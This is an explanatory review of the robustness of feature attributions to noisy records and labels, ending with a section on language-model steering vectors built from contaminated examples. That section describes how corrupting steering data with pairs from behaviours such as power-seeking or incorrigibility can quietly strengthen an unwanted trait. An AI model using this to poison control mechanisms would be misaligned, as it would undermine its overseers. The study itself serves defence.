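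Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are often far too loose. For a full-sized colour photograph with 150,528 values, $2\sqrt d$ is about 776, so the bound would rarely be tight enough to be useful. The bounds also assume exact values of $f(S)$, but in practice analysts estimate these from a sample of replacements.

The extra term for conditional values grows with the correlation between features. For normally distributed data with covariance matrix $\Sigma$,

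$$M=\tfrac12\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}(\Sigma^{-1})-\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma^{-1})}$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ and $\lambda_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest eigenvalues. If $x_1$ has variance 1 and $x_2$ is a copy with noise of variance 1, $M$ is 0.75. If the noise has variance 0.01, $M$ is 7.1, because the smallest disagreement between the two features then says a great deal. Independent features have $M=0$, so the two limits are the same.

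Conditional values are more robust when the model changes instead of the input. Lin and colleagues prove that the scores of two models can differ by at most $2\sqrt d$ times the largest difference between their outputs. This largest difference is taken over realistic inputs for conditional values, but over all inputs, including unrealistic ones, for interventional values and fixed baselines. A developer can also build a model that behaves differently on artificial queries than on real records, so that explanations based on those queries misrepresent its decisions on real records.

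## Feature rankings in tables full of irrelevant columns

Realistic replacement values do not help if the model has learned patterns that arose by chance, which often happens when a table has many columns and few rows. One leukaemia dataset, for example, has 72 samples with 7,129 gene measurements each. If all these measurements were independent random numbers, the strongest correlation between any of them and the diagnosis would typically still be about 0.44. If a model relies on such a column, a faithful attribution will give that column a high score.

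Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoSHAP*, split the leukaemia data into training and test sets in three different ways. All three models classified their test samples perfectly, but the three highest-ranked genes differed from model to model. A laboratory that could follow up only a few genes would have chosen different ones depending on the split. The noise comes from irrelevant columns, and sampling variation determines which of them look useful.

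### Tables with known answers

Shi, Kan and colleagues (2024), in *ChaosMining*, tested rankings on artificial tables generated from 15 formulas, each with one to ten informative columns. In a simple formula such as $y=x_0^2$, the output depends only on the first column. By default, they added 100 columns of random numbers, generated 10,000 rows and trained a small neural network on four-fifths of them. They compared the gradient, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and feature ablation, which sets one feature at a time to zero.

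The main score is the share of the $k$ highest-ranked columns that are informative, where $k$ is the total number of informative columns. With one informative column and 100 irrelevant ones, random rankings would average 0.01. The plain gradient consistently scored highest and needed the least computation. Integrated gradients, however, came closer to the attribution values that the researchers calculated from the true formulas.

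A small example shows how both results can hold. Suppose the network has learned $x_0^2+0.02\,x_1$, where the second term is left over from training on noise. At the input $(0.1,\,1)$, the gradient is $(0.2,\,0.02)$, which ranks the informative column first, while integrated gradients with a zero baseline give $(0.01,\,0.02)$, which ranks the irrelevant column first. The second ranking is correct for this input, because $x_1$ contributes more to the network's output, but the test counts it as an error because $x_1$ is not in the true formula.

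All four methods ranked columns more accurately when the network predicted new data more accurately. No attribution method can identify a relevant column if the network has not learned its effect. Adding irrelevant columns or errors in the target values made both the predictions and the rankings worse, while more training rows improved both. Wider networks predicted less accurately, possibly because the extra units memorised irrelevant columns.

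Shi and colleagues found a similar link in images. They pasted a small photograph onto a larger background, drew a box around the pixels with the highest attributions, and scored the map by the IoU of the box and the photograph, a measure of their overlap. On backgrounds of random noise, with the photograph always in the centre, a ResNet50 had an accuracy of 83% and its gradient map scored 0.66, while the transformer ViT-B/16 had an accuracy of 48% and scored 0.09. But accuracy does not fully determine the quality of the map, since on backgrounds of flowers a ViT-B/16 scored 0.67 with an accuracy of only 53%. One stray pixel can also lower the score sharply by stretching the box across the image.

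The gradient's success does not carry over to harder tables. *A quantitative benchmark of neural network feature selection methods* (Passemiers, Folco and colleagues, 2024) used tables with only 1,000 rows and up to 2,048 columns, in which the informative columns affected the class through non-linear patterns such as a ring or XOR. Gradient-based attributions mostly failed, even with relatively few irrelevant columns, while random forests and TreeSHAP were among the best methods. The shortage of rows may be one reason, since the largest of these tables had fewer than one row per column, while the default tables in *ChaosMining* have about 75 training rows per column. The models may also matter, because TreeSHAP explains decision trees and the gradients came from neural networks.

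### Refitting on resampled rows

A ranking from one fitted model does not reveal how much it depends on the particular rows used for training. RoSHAP, short for robust SHAP, estimates this with a bootstrap:

1. Draw a new training table from the original rows, with replacement. This leaves out about 37% of the rows.
2. Fit a new model to the drawn rows.
3. Compute SHAP values for the rows left out, and add up their absolute values for each column.
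4. Repeat many times, and score each column from its collection of totals.

The score is

$$\mathrm{RoSHAP}_j=(1-P_{0j})\,\frac{m_j^2}{s_j}$$

where $P_{0j}$ is the share of runs in which column $j$ has a total of zero, $m_j$ is the median of its non-zero totals, and $s_j$ is the standard deviation of all its totals. The fraction equals the median multiplied by the ratio of median to standard deviation, so it rewards both strength and steadiness. A column with a median of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 scores 50 if it is never zero. One with half that median but a standard deviation of 0.4 scores 62.5 and ranks higher.

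Xiang and colleagues tested the score on 600 rows of artificial data with 1,000 columns, 10 of which were informative. They used XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.

| Ranking | Informative columns in the top 12 | Rank of the last informative column |
|---|---|---|
| RoSHAP, 1,000 refits | 8 | 85 |
| RoSHAP, 10 refits | 8 | 317 |
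| LIME | 6 | 999 |
| SHAP, single run | 5 | 670 |

The paper's text lists only four informative columns for the single SHAP run, but its full ranking shows a fifth in 12th place. That run assigned no credit to the column with the strongest effect.

That single run was probably unusual. The strongest column had a non-zero total in all 1,000 refits, and Xiang and colleagues used the same model settings throughout. A fairer comparison would average many single runs.

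Even with 1,000 refits, four of the top 12 columns were irrelevant, and two of them ranked above the seventh informative column. More resampling would not necessarily remove them. The simulation's settings imply that the weakest informative column has a true correlation of about 0.11 with the class. With 990 irrelevant columns and 600 rows, the strongest chance correlation is typically about 0.14. Resamples all draw on the same 600 rows, so on average they reproduce that chance correlation, and only new records could show that it arose by chance.

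Refitting a model 1,000 times takes a lot of computation, so Xiang and colleagues argue that about ten refits can be enough. They prove that a column's total attribution approximately follows a normal distribution, which can be estimated from a few refits. But the proof assumes that the attributions of different rows vary independently, whereas all the rows in a refit share one fitted model. If that model drops a column, the column's attribution becomes zero for every row. One informative column had a total of zero in 37% of the refits. Ten refits also give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, typically off by about a quarter even when the totals are normally distributed. The strongest column scored 768 with ten refits and 513 with 1,000.

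In the leukaemia data, a few samples can dominate the totals, so the researchers used 500 refits instead of relying on the normal approximation. Models trained on the top-ranked genes had high accuracy, but this is weak evidence that the genes are the right ones, since the three single runs also predicted perfectly with different genes at the top.

### One model or many

RoSHAP describes what a fitting procedure tends to find in data like these, which is what a biologist choosing genes needs to know, but it does not describe a deployed model. If a bank's model ignores income, a SHAP score of zero for income is correct, even if almost every refitted model would use income. Resampling is therefore not a data-centric correction for the bank.

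A single model's feature ranking can differ greatly from those the same fitting procedure typically produces. In their work on the attribution impossibility, Caraker and colleagues compared SHAP rankings from 50 models of a breast cancer dataset. The order of two closely related measurements, worst perimeter and worst area, had a flip rate of 48%, close to that of a coin toss. They note that each ranking faithfully reflects its own model but does not replicate. *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2026) describes an ensemble for heart disease data in which one model ranked diastolic and systolic blood pressure first and second, while some others ranked them last.

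The choice of rows to explain can matter much less. In *φ-Table* (2025), SHAP rankings computed from 50 rows agreed closely with rankings from up to 600. An analyst who resamples only the explained rows may therefore see stable rankings and miss the variation between fitted models.

How much a ranking varies also depends on the method. *A Comparative Study of Feature Selection Methods for EHR Diagnosis Codes* (2026) resampled health records and compared the lists of the 100 highest-ranked diagnosis codes. Two lists typically shared about 87 codes when both were made with SHAP and LightGBM together, and about 82 when both were made with elastic net. LightGBM is another program for boosted trees, and elastic net is a penalised linear model. Researchers test circuits in language models in the same way, resampling prompts instead of rows.

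*First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) describes why the rankings of related columns are unstable in boosted trees. When two columns carry nearly the same information, the first tree picks one by a tiny margin and removes part of its signal from the errors that later trees have to correct. The remaining errors slightly favour the same column, so later trees tend to pick it again. That column ends up with most of the credit, even though its initial lead was almost accidental.

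Training a larger model makes the rankings less stable. On artificial data whose related columns had a correlation of 0.9, stability was 0.958 for the best single model and 0.938 for one with about 15,000 trees. Averaging SHAP values over independently trained models raised it to about 0.977. On the breast cancer data, averaging over deliberately varied models raised stability from 0.376 to 0.925.

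RoSHAP handles duplicate columns less well than a simple average does. If each of two duplicates has a total of $m$ in half of the refits and zero in the other half, its standard deviation is $m/2$ and its RoSHAP score is $m$. A column without a duplicate, with the same median and a standard deviation of $m/10$, would score about $10m$. Averaging would only halve each duplicate's credit, but RoSHAP cuts it to a tenth. A biologist using RoSHAP could therefore miss an important gene because another gene behaves almost identically.

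### Noisy entries in business records

Someone who has to explain a deployed model can test its attributions without refitting it. Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Measuring the Fragility of Trust*, do this for business records, where incomes are rounded and updates arrive late. Here the noise is measurement error, and the tables have only 19 to 31 columns. Their score, the Credibility Index via Explanation Stability (CIES), compares a record's attributions $\phi(x)$ with those of $K=20$ noisy copies $x'_k$:

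$$\mathrm{CIES}(x)=\max\left(0,\ 1-\frac{\frac1K\sum_k\sum_j w_j\,|\phi_j(x)-\phi_j(x'_k)|}{\sum_j w_j\,|\phi_j(x)|}\right)$$

The weight $w_j$ is inversely proportional to the column's rank in the original explanation, so changes in the highest-ranked columns count most. A CIES of 1 means that the attributions did not change. If two columns have attributions of 3 and 1, and noise changes them to 2.4 and 1.3, CIES is 0.79.

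The Telco dataset describes 7,043 telephone customers, and the models predict who will leave. When Văduva and colleagues increased the noise from 1% to 10% of each numerical value, CIES fell from 0.979 to 0.920 for a random forest, from 0.890 to 0.787 for XGBoost and from 0.882 to 0.761 for LightGBM. Ten times as much noise only doubled LightGBM's shortfall from a score of 1, from 12% to 24%. A tree's output is constant between its split points and jumps at them, so even a tiny error can change the explanation if it moves a value across a split. A random forest averages many independently grown trees, so with 200 trees each jump has little effect on the output.

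The random forest's advantage comes partly from its more stable predictions. Records whose predicted probability hardly changed also tended to have stable explanations, with a rank correlation of 0.72 for the random forest and 0.33 to 0.44 for the boosted models. Văduva and colleagues argue that a manager who gets inconsistent reasons will distrust them whatever the cause, though an engineer still needs to know the cause to fix the problem.

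The noise may also be less realistic than it sounds. In the published algorithm, the analyst rescales the columns, then adds noise in proportion to each rescaled value. If the rescaling centres a column on its average, as standardisation does, a customer with nearly average charges gets almost no noise. The researchers treat scores above 0.8 as highly credible, but don't derive this threshold from any decision that depends on the explanation.

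The Telco models in this test were trained with extra data from SMOTE, which creates artificial records of the rarer class. On a smaller dataset of 1,470 employees, SMOTE raised LightGBM's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.375 to 0.448 but lowered CIES from 0.936 to 0.700. These scores compare two different models, one trained with SMOTE and one without. Changing the training data can therefore improve predictions but produce a model with less stable explanations. CIES can reveal such problems, but it does not correct the records.

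### Half a million genetic variants

*Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics* measures recall, precision and variability on a much larger table. The table covers more than half a million genetic variants in about 300,000 participants from UK Biobank, a British health database. The networks predict height adjusted for age and sex.

The researchers added 400 artificial variants with known effects and measured recall, the share of these variants that reach the top 1% of the ranking. A random ranking would average 0.01. Some of the variants are additive, meaning that each copy a person carries has the same effect. Others are dominant, with the full effect from one copy, or recessive, with an effect only from two. The remaining variants affect height only when paired with another variant.

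The researchers had to estimate precision differently, because nobody knows which real variants affect height. They gave another network an equal number of decoys, made by shuffling real variants between participants. They assumed that the top of the ranking contains as many irrelevant real variants as decoys, so they estimated precision as 1 minus the ratio of decoys to real variants there. To measure variability, they trained ten networks and divided the standard deviation of each variant's scores by the mean of those scores.

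| Method | Recall, additive | Recall, dominant | Recall, recessive | Recall, pairs | Precision, top 1% | Median variability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.92 | 0.38 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Separate linear regression for each variant | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.00 | – | – |

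The additive variants were easy to find because their correlations with height were at least 0.018, while the strongest chance correlation in a table with this many rows would be about 0.01. The networks outperformed separate regressions mainly in finding recessive and paired variants, but even the best method missed about four-fifths of the paired ones.

DeepLIFT and a gradient-based version of SHAP gave almost the same results as integrated gradients, and SmoothGrad helped all three. The researchers credit the averaging of noise, but another possible explanation is the baseline, which they set to each variant's most common genotype. Only 10–14% of participants carried a given dominant artificial variant, so for everyone else the input equalled the baseline and integrated gradients gave a score of zero. SmoothGrad's noise moves every participant's input away from the baseline, so everyone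 contributes to the average. Consistent with this, SmoothGrad hardly changed the recall or precision of the plain gradient, which needs no baseline.

The gradient's precision of 0.92 corresponds to about 10,800 real variants and 900 decoys in the top 1%. The true precision may be lower. Real variants close together on a chromosome are often correlated, so an irrelevant one can rank highly because of a neighbour's effect. Shuffling breaks the decoys' links to the real variants, so decoys can't rank highly for this reason. The researchers suggest knockoffs, artificial variables that preserve these correlations, as a more accurate but more computationally demanding alternative.

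A typical variant's score varied between networks by about 40% of its average. All ten networks learned from the same participants, so the variability figures leave out the sampling variation that RoSHAP measures. The median also covers every variant, including many with little or no effect on height, so it is a poor guide to the stability of the few that a geneticist would follow up.

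## Repairing noisy records and labels before explaining

Resampling can show that a feature ranking depends on noisy records, but it leaves the errors in the table. An analyst can instead correct the records and then use the cleaner data to train or explain a model. *DenoGrad* (Alonso-Ramos, Aguilera-Martos and colleagues, November 2025, revised 2026) offers a simple way to do this. Its premise is that what counts as noise depends on the task, so it uses a neural network that already performs the task well to decide which records look wrong. The noise it corrects is measurement error in both the features and the target.

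### Why a network can learn the signal first

The network learns from the same noisy records it will later correct, so it must pick up the pattern without the errors. Alonso-Ramos and colleagues give two reasons this can happen. Random errors tend to cancel during training, because some records pull the network's output too high and others too low. Neural networks also have a spectral bias, which means they learn smooth, broad patterns before sharp, local ones.

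A linear model trained by gradient descent shows a similar effect. The training targets are a sum of separate patterns across the records, and after $t$ steps the model has fitted a share

$$1-(1-a)^t$$

of each pattern, where $a$ is the learning rate times the strength of that pattern in the features. A real trend usually follows the strongest patterns, while random errors spread over all of them. With $a=0.1$ for the trend and $a=0.001$ for a typical error pattern, the model has fitted 99% of the trend after 50 steps but only 5% of the error. After 5,000 steps it has fitted 99% of both. If a network trains for that long, its predictions match the noisy targets and it can no longer find anything to correct.

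### Changing the records instead of the network

Training normally changes a network's weights to reduce its errors. DenoGrad keeps the weights fixed and changes the records:

1. Train a network $f$ on the noisy records, or take one already in use, and freeze it.
2. For each record, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the features, $g_x$, and the target, $g_y$.
3. Skip the record if the error $|f(x)-y|$ is at or below a threshold $\tau$. This leaves some variation in the data and avoids over-smoothing.
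4. Otherwise, move the record a distance $\eta$ against the gradient:

$$(x,y)\leftarrow(x,y)-\eta\,\frac{(g_x,\,g_y)}{\|(g_x,\,g_y)\|}$$

5. Repeat until every error is within the threshold or the procedure reaches a set number of rounds.

Suppose the network has learned $f(x)=2x$, and a record has $x=1.0$ and $y=3.0$. The network predicts 2, so the error is 1. For the squared loss $(2x-y)^2$, the gradient is $(-4,\,2)$, which has length 4.47. A step of length $\eta=0.1$ against the gradient moves the record to about $(1.089,\,2.955)$ and shrinks the error to about 0.78. Further small steps would take it towards $(1.4,\,2.8)$, the nearest point on the network's line.

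The nearest point may not be the correct record. If the feature was right and a clerk wrote 3 instead of 2 for the target, the correct record is $(1,\,2)$. DenoGrad improves the target from 3 to 2.8 but moves the feature away from its correct value of 1. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline would then give the feature a score of 2.8 for the cleaned record, instead of 2.

With a squared loss, $g_x=2\,(f(x)-y)\,\nabla f(x)$, so DenoGrad changes each feature in proportion to its input gradient, which is the simplest attribution score. Errors in a feature that doesn't affect the network's output therefore stay in the data. The gradient is often unstable in deep networks, which makes the corrections unstable too.

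The method works with many kinds of network but needs their gradients. It also needs the target, so it cannot clean the record of a house that has not been sold yet. It leaves the reference network unchanged, but the experiments train new models on the cleaned data.

Time series need an extra step, because the same reading appears in many overlapping windows. If a network predicts the next hour from the previous 24, most readings are used as an input 24 times and as a target once. The revised method averages the gradients from all the windows that contain a reading. If three windows give changes of +0.3, −0.1 and +0.1, the reading moves by their average, +0.1. The first version corrected readings only as inputs. Alonso-Ramos and colleagues found that correcting the targets as well reduced later prediction errors more consistently, especially for time series.

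### Ten datasets and seven rivals

The revised study uses five tables and five time series, with 1,576 to 117,915 records each, on subjects such as house prices, Parkinson's disease and the weather. It compares DenoGrad with seven other denoisers, and trains models ranging from ridge regression to boosted trees and neural networks on the cleaned data. PyPI's *DenoGrad*, the page for the software in Python's public package index, gives the average ranks, where 1 is best:

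| Measure | DenoGrad | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in later predictions | 3.1 | Kalman filter, 1.5 |
| Distance between the original and cleaned data | 1.7 | Principal component analysis, 2.3 |
| Preservation of correlations between features | 2.1 | DN-ResNet, 1.9 |

The distance in the second row is the sliced Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the distribution of records has moved, averaged over many one-dimensional projections.

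A denoiser can score best on one of these measures without being useful. The Kalman filter, which smooths a series by treating each reading as a noisy measurement of a slowly changing value, improved predictions most but badly distorted the data. DN-ResNet, a network that estimates the noise and subtracts it, preserved correlations best, but Alonso-Ramos and colleagues concluded in the first version of the study that it barely changed the data. The argument for DenoGrad is that it does fairly well on all three measures.

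In the revised study, prediction improved by an average of 98.4% for one time series, ECL, and 97.6% for Microsoft's share price. But the test records were cleaned as well as the training records, so these figures don't show how well the models would predict raw data.

The first version did include a test on raw data, which covered the same ten datasets and four artificial ones, with simpler models. The table shows how many combinations of dataset and model had better predictions on raw test data after training on cleaned data, and how many had scores at least 20% lower.

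| Denoiser | Tables: better (of 35) | Tables: much worse | Time series: better (of 42) | Time series: much worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenoGrad | 15 | 2 | 23 | 4 |
| Denoising autoencoder | 9 | 8 | 19 | 4 |
| Principal component analysis | 8 | 8 | 16 | 3 |
| DN-ResNet | 9 | 0 | 14 | 3 |
| Kalman filter | 5 | 22 | 10 | 22 |

DenoGrad produced the most improvements and rarely did much harm, but it helped in only 38 of 77 cases. In at least nine of its 23 improvements for time series, the model still did worse than always predicting the average. The Kalman filter did best on cleaned test data in the revised study but was among the worst here. The revised treatment of time series might do better on raw data than the first version did.

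None of these experiments compares an attribution with a known answer. Better prediction is only indirect evidence of better explanation. The two improved together in the tests by Shi and colleagues, but the leukaemia models of Xiang and colleagues predicted perfectly and still ranked different genes highest. A direct test would add noise to a table whose informative columns are known, clean it, and compare the attributions before and after cleaning.

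### Confirming what the network already believes

The main objection to DenoGrad is that it is circular. It moves records towards one network's predictions, then treats the closer agreement as a sign of cleaner data. This makes the results hard to interpret when the test data is cleaned too. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the network returns the same number for every record. Its feature gradients are zero, so DenoGrad changes only the targets and pulls them all towards that number. Any later model can then predict the cleaned targets with almost no error, even though the network used for cleaning has learned nothing.

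The measures of preserved distribution would expose this case, because the targets would lose nearly all their variation, but they would not expose a systematic error. Suppose the true rule is $y=2x$, but a faulty instrument adds 1 to almost every target. The network learns $2x+1$, which fits the wrong records exactly, so DenoGrad leaves them unchanged. If one record comes from a working instrument and correctly reads $(1,\,2)$, DenoGrad pulls it towards $(0.6,\,2.2)$, on the false line. The data as a whole hardly change, so the measures would not show that a correct record had been corrupted.

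DenoGrad can also erase a real effect that is too rare for the network to have learned. Suppose a mutation raises the outcome by 1 in a few patients. A patient with the mutation and $x=1$ has the record $(1,\,3)$, the same as the noisy record in the example above, so DenoGrad moves it towards the rule for everyone else. Attributions for a model trained on the cleaned data may then give the mutation almost no credit, and they will be stable and faithful to that model.

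Alonso-Ramos and colleagues designed the method for Gaussian noise that averages zero and has constant variance, and they acknowledge that real noise does not always fit this description. Even zero-mean noise causes a systematic error when it affects the features. If $y=2x$ but the recorded feature is $x$ plus independent noise, the best linear fit has the slope

$$2\times\frac{\mathrm{Var}(x)}{\mathrm{Var}(x)+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

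When the noise and the feature have equal variances, the fitted slope is 1 instead of 2. This slope is right for predicting from equally noisy readings. However, DenoGrad would pull the records towards it, and a gradient attribution from a later model would understate the feature's true effect by half. If the noise has only 1% of the feature's variance, the slope is 1.98 and the error is negligible.

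Only information from outside the network can show whether the cleaned records are closer to the truth. A laboratory could remeasure a sample of the records with a better instrument and check whether DenoGrad had moved the original values towards the new readings.

### Wrong labels for human-named concepts

Some models build their explanation into the prediction. A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that people have named, such as a bird's tail shape or back colour, and then uses only those concepts to predict the species. The weights of the second step show how much each concept counts. Someone has to label the concepts in the training images. *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, Mun and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when these labels are wrong.

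Their main dataset, CUB, has 200 bird species, 112 concepts and 5,994 training images. They flipped each concept label between present and absent with a fixed probability, and replaced species labels at the same rate. The concept alignment score in the table measures how well the model's internal representation of each concept matches the concept's true labels. The last two columns show the accuracy after a person supplies the true values of five concepts for each test image. These concepts are chosen either at random or because the model was least certain about them.

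| Wrong labels | Concept accuracy | Concept alignment | Species accuracy | After 5 random corrections | After correcting the 5 most uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.5% | 84.3% | 74.3% | 75.6% | 81.8% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 71.8% | 50.3% | 56.2% | 71.2% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 58.4% | 4.0% | 4.8% | 6.9% |

At a concept accuracy of 85.4%, the model gets about 16 concepts wrong per image, compared with four when the labels are clean. Almost all the damage came from noise in the concept labels. Wrong species labels alone did little harm, probably because the second step is a single linear layer with limited capacity to memorise errors. On AwA2, a set of animal photographs with only 50 classes, species accuracy fell less at first, from 86.5% to 82.3% with 20% noise, but dropped to 41.9% with 40%.

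The errors were concentrated in the about 23% of concepts that lost more accuracy than average, which Park and colleagues call susceptible. With 20% noise, the model's accuracy was 66% on the susceptible concepts and 99% on the others. Rare concepts are clearly vulnerable to label noise. If a concept is present in 5% of images and annotators get 20% of its labels wrong, 4% of all images are correctly labeled "present" and 19% are falsely labeled "present", so only about one in six "present" labels is right.

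These errors also distort the explanation. For Le Conte's sparrow, concepts such as a grey back had the largest weights in the clean model. Their order hardly changed with 20% noise, but with 40% they lost most of their influence and irrelevant concepts gained large weights. In 189 of the 200 species, the five most influential concepts were all susceptible, so label noise tends to affect the concepts that a reader would see at the top of the explanation.

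Park and colleagues measure a concept's uncertainty by its entropy, which is highest when the predicted probability is 0.5:

$$H(p)=-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$$

With 20% noise, correcting the five most uncertain concepts raised species accuracy by 21 percentage points, while correcting five random ones raised it by 6. Correcting ten raised it to 82.0%. The same corrections help a model trained on clean labels, by 7.5 points for five concepts, so noisy training labels don't account for all of the gain. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that favours flat regions of the loss, added a few more points at this noise level, but it changes the model.

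Correcting concepts at prediction time does not fix the wrong training labels or the weights learned from them. At 40% noise, even if a person corrected every concept, species accuracy would rise to only 53.1%, because the second step has learned the wrong links between concepts and species. The weights would still be misleading even though the displayed concepts would all be true. Mistakes made while correcting concepts also did more damage in models trained on noisy labels.

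This approach is less circular than DenoGrad because a person supplies the answer, although the model chooses what to check. It still depends on the model being uncertain where it is wrong. Random mistakes tend to produce uncertainty, because similar images have conflicting labels. But if every annotator makes the same mistake, such as calling a grey back blue, the labels agree and the model will be confidently wrong. Park and colleagues caution that their method assumes well-calibrated uncertainty, which may not hold when data are scarce or highly imbalanced.

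### Using attributions to find noisy records

Attributions can also help find corrupted records. In *Machine Unlearning for Robust DNNs*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2025) assume that a network has to rely on unusual features to fit a corrupted record. For each record, they score every neuron in one layer by the size of its activation times its gradient, and keep the neuron's largest score across all the outputs. They then use these scores to divide the records into two groups with a Gaussian mixture model, which describes data as a blend of bell-shaped clusters, and treat one group as clean and the other as noisy.

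Jin and colleagues then remove the 15% of neurons in that layer whose activations best distinguish the two groups, and continue training the network on the supposedly clean records. In one experiment, they added noise to half of the CIFAR-10 training images. The original network had an accuracy of 69.4%, a new network trained only on the selected records reached 73.0%, and the full procedure reached 80.2%.

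The new network is the best test of the selection because it involves no pruning. It beat the original at only three of the study's eight noise levels, and at one level its accuracy was almost ten points lower. Training on fewer images may explain some of the losses, but the selection did not reliably help on its own. The pruning rule does not explain the gain from the full procedure either, since four simpler rules gave accuracies of 78.5% to 79.9%. The comparison lacks a network that continues training on a random selection of the same size, which would show how much of the gain comes from extra training.

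Jin and colleagues added the noise themselves, so they knew which images were noisy, but they do not report how many the method found. The two groups could reflect something else, such as the difference between animals and vehicles, since CIFAR-10 contains both. The paper's abstract mentions wrong labels, but the experiments tested only noise in the inputs.

Using attributions to select records is also circular in the same way as DenoGrad, because the scores come from a network trained on the noisy data. If most photographs of ships carry the same watermark, a network may learn to recognise ships by it. The few ship photographs without the watermark would then have unusual attributions, and an analyst who discarded them would remove the best evidence that the network had learned the wrong feature.

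## Language-model concept directions from contaminated examples

After cleaning a model's training records, researchers usually have to train a new model. A concept direction is easier to repair because they compute it from a separate set of example texts and can recompute it without changing the model. But these examples can also be mislabeled, contain meaningless text, or bring in an unwanted topic along with the concept.

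### Subtracting one average from another

Suppose researchers want a direction for power-seeking. They collect questions, each with one answer that shows a desire for power and one that doesn't. In the multiple-choice version that *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) uses, the two texts in a pair differ only in the answer choice at the end. The researchers run the model on every text, record its activations at one layer, and subtract the average without the concept from the average with it:

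$$v=\mu_+-\mu_-$$

Anything both groups share equally, such as the subject of the questions, cancels out. To steer the model, the researchers add a multiple of $v$ to its activations while it writes. They can also detect the concept by using the activations' component along $v$ as a score for how strongly a text expresses it.

A suppressor variable has the same average in both groups, so a difference of means excludes it without the covariance correction that linear models need. However, the difference of means also includes everything besides the concept that differs between the groups.

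Now suppose that a share $e$ of the pairs expresses something else, and that those pairs alone would give the direction $u$. The average of a mixed group is the weighted average of its parts, so if $\nu_+$ and $\nu_-$ are the averages of the contaminated texts,

$$v'=\big[(1-e)\mu_++e\,\nu_+\big]-\big[(1-e)\mu_-+e\,\nu_-\big]=(1-e)\,v+e\,u$$

If $e=0.3$, $v=(1,0)$ and $u=(0,1)$, the result is $(0.7,\,0.3)$, which points 23 degrees away from the wanted direction. A text with activations of $(0,1)$ contains none of the concept but scores 0.39, compared with 0.92 for a text at $(1,0)$. If $u$ were three times as long, the result would be $(0.7,\,0.9)$, which is 52 degrees away. Collecting more examples from the same source would not help, because $e$ would stay the same.

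### Random text, swapped labels and other behaviours

In *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (March 2026), Anderson, Oozeer and colleagues measured how much contamination steering can tolerate. They used three language models with 3 to 7 billion parameters and six behaviours, including power-seeking, wealth-seeking and incorrigibility (resisting changes to one's goals). Each behaviour had 1,000 pairs of answers, 800 for computing the direction and 200 for testing it. The researchers corrupted up to 40% of the training pairs by replacing them with random characters, swapping the labels within each pair, or substituting pairs from another behaviour.

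The table below, which is not in the paper, shows the different effects that the formula for $v'$ predicts at 30% corruption, assuming that $u$ and $v$ have the same length. The last two rows use similarities that Anderson and colleagues measured between behaviours. A cosine of 1 means that two directions are the same, 0 means they are perpendicular and −1 means they are opposite.

| Corrupted pairs | Remaining length along the wanted direction | Cosine with the wanted direction | Cosine with the unwanted direction, before and after |
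|---|---|---|---|
| Random text ($u=0$) | 0.70 | 1.00 | – |
| Swapped labels ($u=-v$) | 0.40 | 1.00 | – |
| Unrelated behaviour | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0 → 0.39 |
| Opposed behaviour: incorrigibility in data for coordinating with other AIs | 0.50 | 0.91 | −0.67 → −0.31 |
| Similar behaviour: power-seeking in data for coordinating with other AIs | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.80 → 0.90 |

The measured directions followed this pattern. Random text and swapped labels mainly shortened the vector, while other behaviours also turned it.

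Steering mostly worked well with up to 10–20% corruption of any kind. Random text did little harm even at 40%, but swapped labels considerably weakened steering for most behaviours above 20%. Inserting pairs from another behaviour strengthened that unwanted trait. These pairs weakened the wanted trait if the two behaviours were opposed, but sometimes strengthened it if they were similar. Anderson and colleagues warn that the unwanted trait could go unnoticed because the wanted one still responds as expected. A short test of general knowledge would not reveal it either, since scores hardly changed. In a few cases, the inserted pairs failed to strengthen the unwanted trait in the two larger models.

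Shortening matters partly because the researchers chose the steering strength using the clean direction and then kept it fixed. A user can compensate for most of the lost length by increasing the strength, but this does not remove the sampling error in the averages, which stays the same size as the vector shrinks. With 40% of labels swapped, only a fifth of the vector's length remains, so the error is five times as large relative to that length as before.

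### The Lee–Valiant mean

Since the direction depends on two averages, one possible repair is to compute averages that outliers affect less. Anderson and colleagues had the most success with the estimator that Lee and Valiant (2022), in *Optimal Sub-Gaussian Mean Estimation in Very High Dimensions*, introduced. It works on each group of activations separately:

1. Estimate a rough centre $\kappa$ from some of the examples. To do this, divide them into batches, average each batch, and take the median of these averages for every coordinate.
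2. Set aside the $t$ examples farthest from $\kappa$.
3. Add up the remaining examples' deviations from $\kappa$, leaving out those used in step 1, and divide by the total number of examples $n$:

$$\hat\mu=\kappa+\frac1n\sum_{i\ \text{kept}}(x_i-\kappa)$$

The procedure treats each example it leaves out as if it were at the centre, $\kappa$. Suppose that 240 of 800 examples are contaminated and that $\kappa$ is the average of all 800. If the procedure leaves out the 160 farthest examples and all of them are contaminated, 80 contaminated examples remain. The 160 counted as $\kappa$ add the equivalent of another 48, because $\kappa$ is itself 30% contaminated. The effective contamination drops from 30% to 16%. This calculation ignores the examples used only in step 1.

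In the experiments, the estimator restored steering to its clean-data level when up to 30% of the data was random text. It came close with swapped labels, except at 40% corruption. It also mostly undid the effects of opposed behaviours and had almost no effect on clean datasets.

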